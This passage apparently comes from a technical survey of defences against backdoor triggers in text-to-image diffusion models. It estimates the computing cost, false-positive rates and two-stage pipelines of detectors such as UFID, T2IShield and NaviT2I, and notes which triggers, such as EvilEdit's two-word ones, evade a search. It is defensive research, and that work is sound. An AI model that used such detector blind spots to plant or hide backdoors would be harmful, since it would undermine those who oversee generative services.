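| UFID | 200 | 150 to 200 | 26 to 33 s |
| BlackMirror | Up to 300 | Up to 250 | Up to 37 s, plus two language models |

The times for SET and BlackMirror are estimates based on the 0.15 seconds per step in the RTX 3090 timings. The first five of SET's 30 steps are ordinary steps that can be used to start the picture. BlackMirror's first stage alone flagged 93% of clean prompts, so most prompts would need its five extra pictures.

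Guan and colleagues report that UFID only slightly increases the running time on Stable Diffusion, but they used a server with four A100 cards, whereas Zhai and colleagues processed prompts one at a time on a single card. A powerful server can generate several pictures at once, so the customer may not wait much longer, but the service still has to generate the extra pictures. If its cards are already busy, it would need several times as many.

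NaviT2I needs more computation for longer prompts. A prompt with 30 tokens besides stopwords would need 31 steps, or about 5.5 seconds at the measured speed. On a fast model that generates a picture in four steps, NaviT2I's seven steps would take more computation than generating the picture. UFID would still take about as much computation as generating four pictures, and FTT would still add almost none, but neither detector's accuracy would be guaranteed on such a model.

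Rewriting the prompt adds no denoising steps. The 2024 edits are simple text operations, while PEPPER runs a language model on every prompt, clean or triggered.

Some detectors also take a long time to set up. T2IShield's timing table lists 0.72 seconds for training CDA, but that excludes generating the 6,000 pictures whose attention maps CDA learns from, which would take about 23 hours at 14 seconds each. SET's 1,000 reference prompts need 30,000 denoising steps, or about 75 minutes on the RTX 3090, and a service would have to repeat this setup for each new model.

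### A cheap check followed by a slow one

A service could run a fast detector on every prompt and a slower method on the prompts it flags. T2IShield works this way, and its second stage searches the flagged prompts for the trigger. The search took an average of 39.4 seconds on the RTX 3080 with CLIP as the similarity measure.

The 39.4-second average is probably too low for triggered prompts. At 14 seconds per picture, that is time for only 2.8 pictures, but finding a trigger at the end of an eight-token prompt takes six. Many searches must have ended early. A search that clears a clean prompt because neither half matches takes only two pictures, or 28 seconds.

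Generating pictures for 10,000 prompts takes 39 hours on this card. With one triggered prompt in 1,000 and an average of 39.4 seconds per search, the second stage would add:

| First stage | Prompts flagged | Time for the searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 109 hours |
| FTT | 4,918 | 54 hours |
| CDA | 2,353 | 26 hours |
| NaviT2I, at 11.5% false positives | 1,159 | 13 hours |
| Any detector, at 0.1% false positives | About 20 | 13 minutes |

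The first stage's false-positive rate determines almost all of the added computing time. With CDA, the searches increase the service's computing time by two thirds, even though CDA itself adds very little. NaviT2I's own checks take about 6.5 hours on this slower card, which brings its total to 19 hours, still less than CDA's. NaviT2I also loses the benefit of refusing a prompt early, because the search has to generate an image from the full prompt for comparison.

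The second stage also makes mistakes. If its precision and recall both equalled its best F1 of 86.4%, it would wrongly confirm 13.6% of the clean prompts it checked. Used after CDA, it would confirm about eight of the 10 triggered prompts and 320 clean ones, so 2.5% of the confirmed alarms would be real. That is six times the share for CDA alone, but still far too low to justify refusing every confirmed prompt.

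Even this may be optimistic, because the two stages can raise false alarms on the same prompts. A prompt with one dominant subject may have similar attention maps and produce a similar picture from half its words. The search also misses EvilEdit's two-word triggers, so GrainPS would suit that attack better because it needs no separate search.

A service can, however, compare confirmed prompts instead of judging each one separately. The eight triggered prompts would all point to the same word, while the 320 false alarms would be spread over many words. Common words such as "cat" would also recur, so the service could test each frequent word in a few unrelated prompts and see whether the same unexpected content appears. Once the service has found the trigger, Refact can erase it from the model in about 63 seconds. Until then, the service could send flagged prompts to a rewriter instead of refusing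 them.
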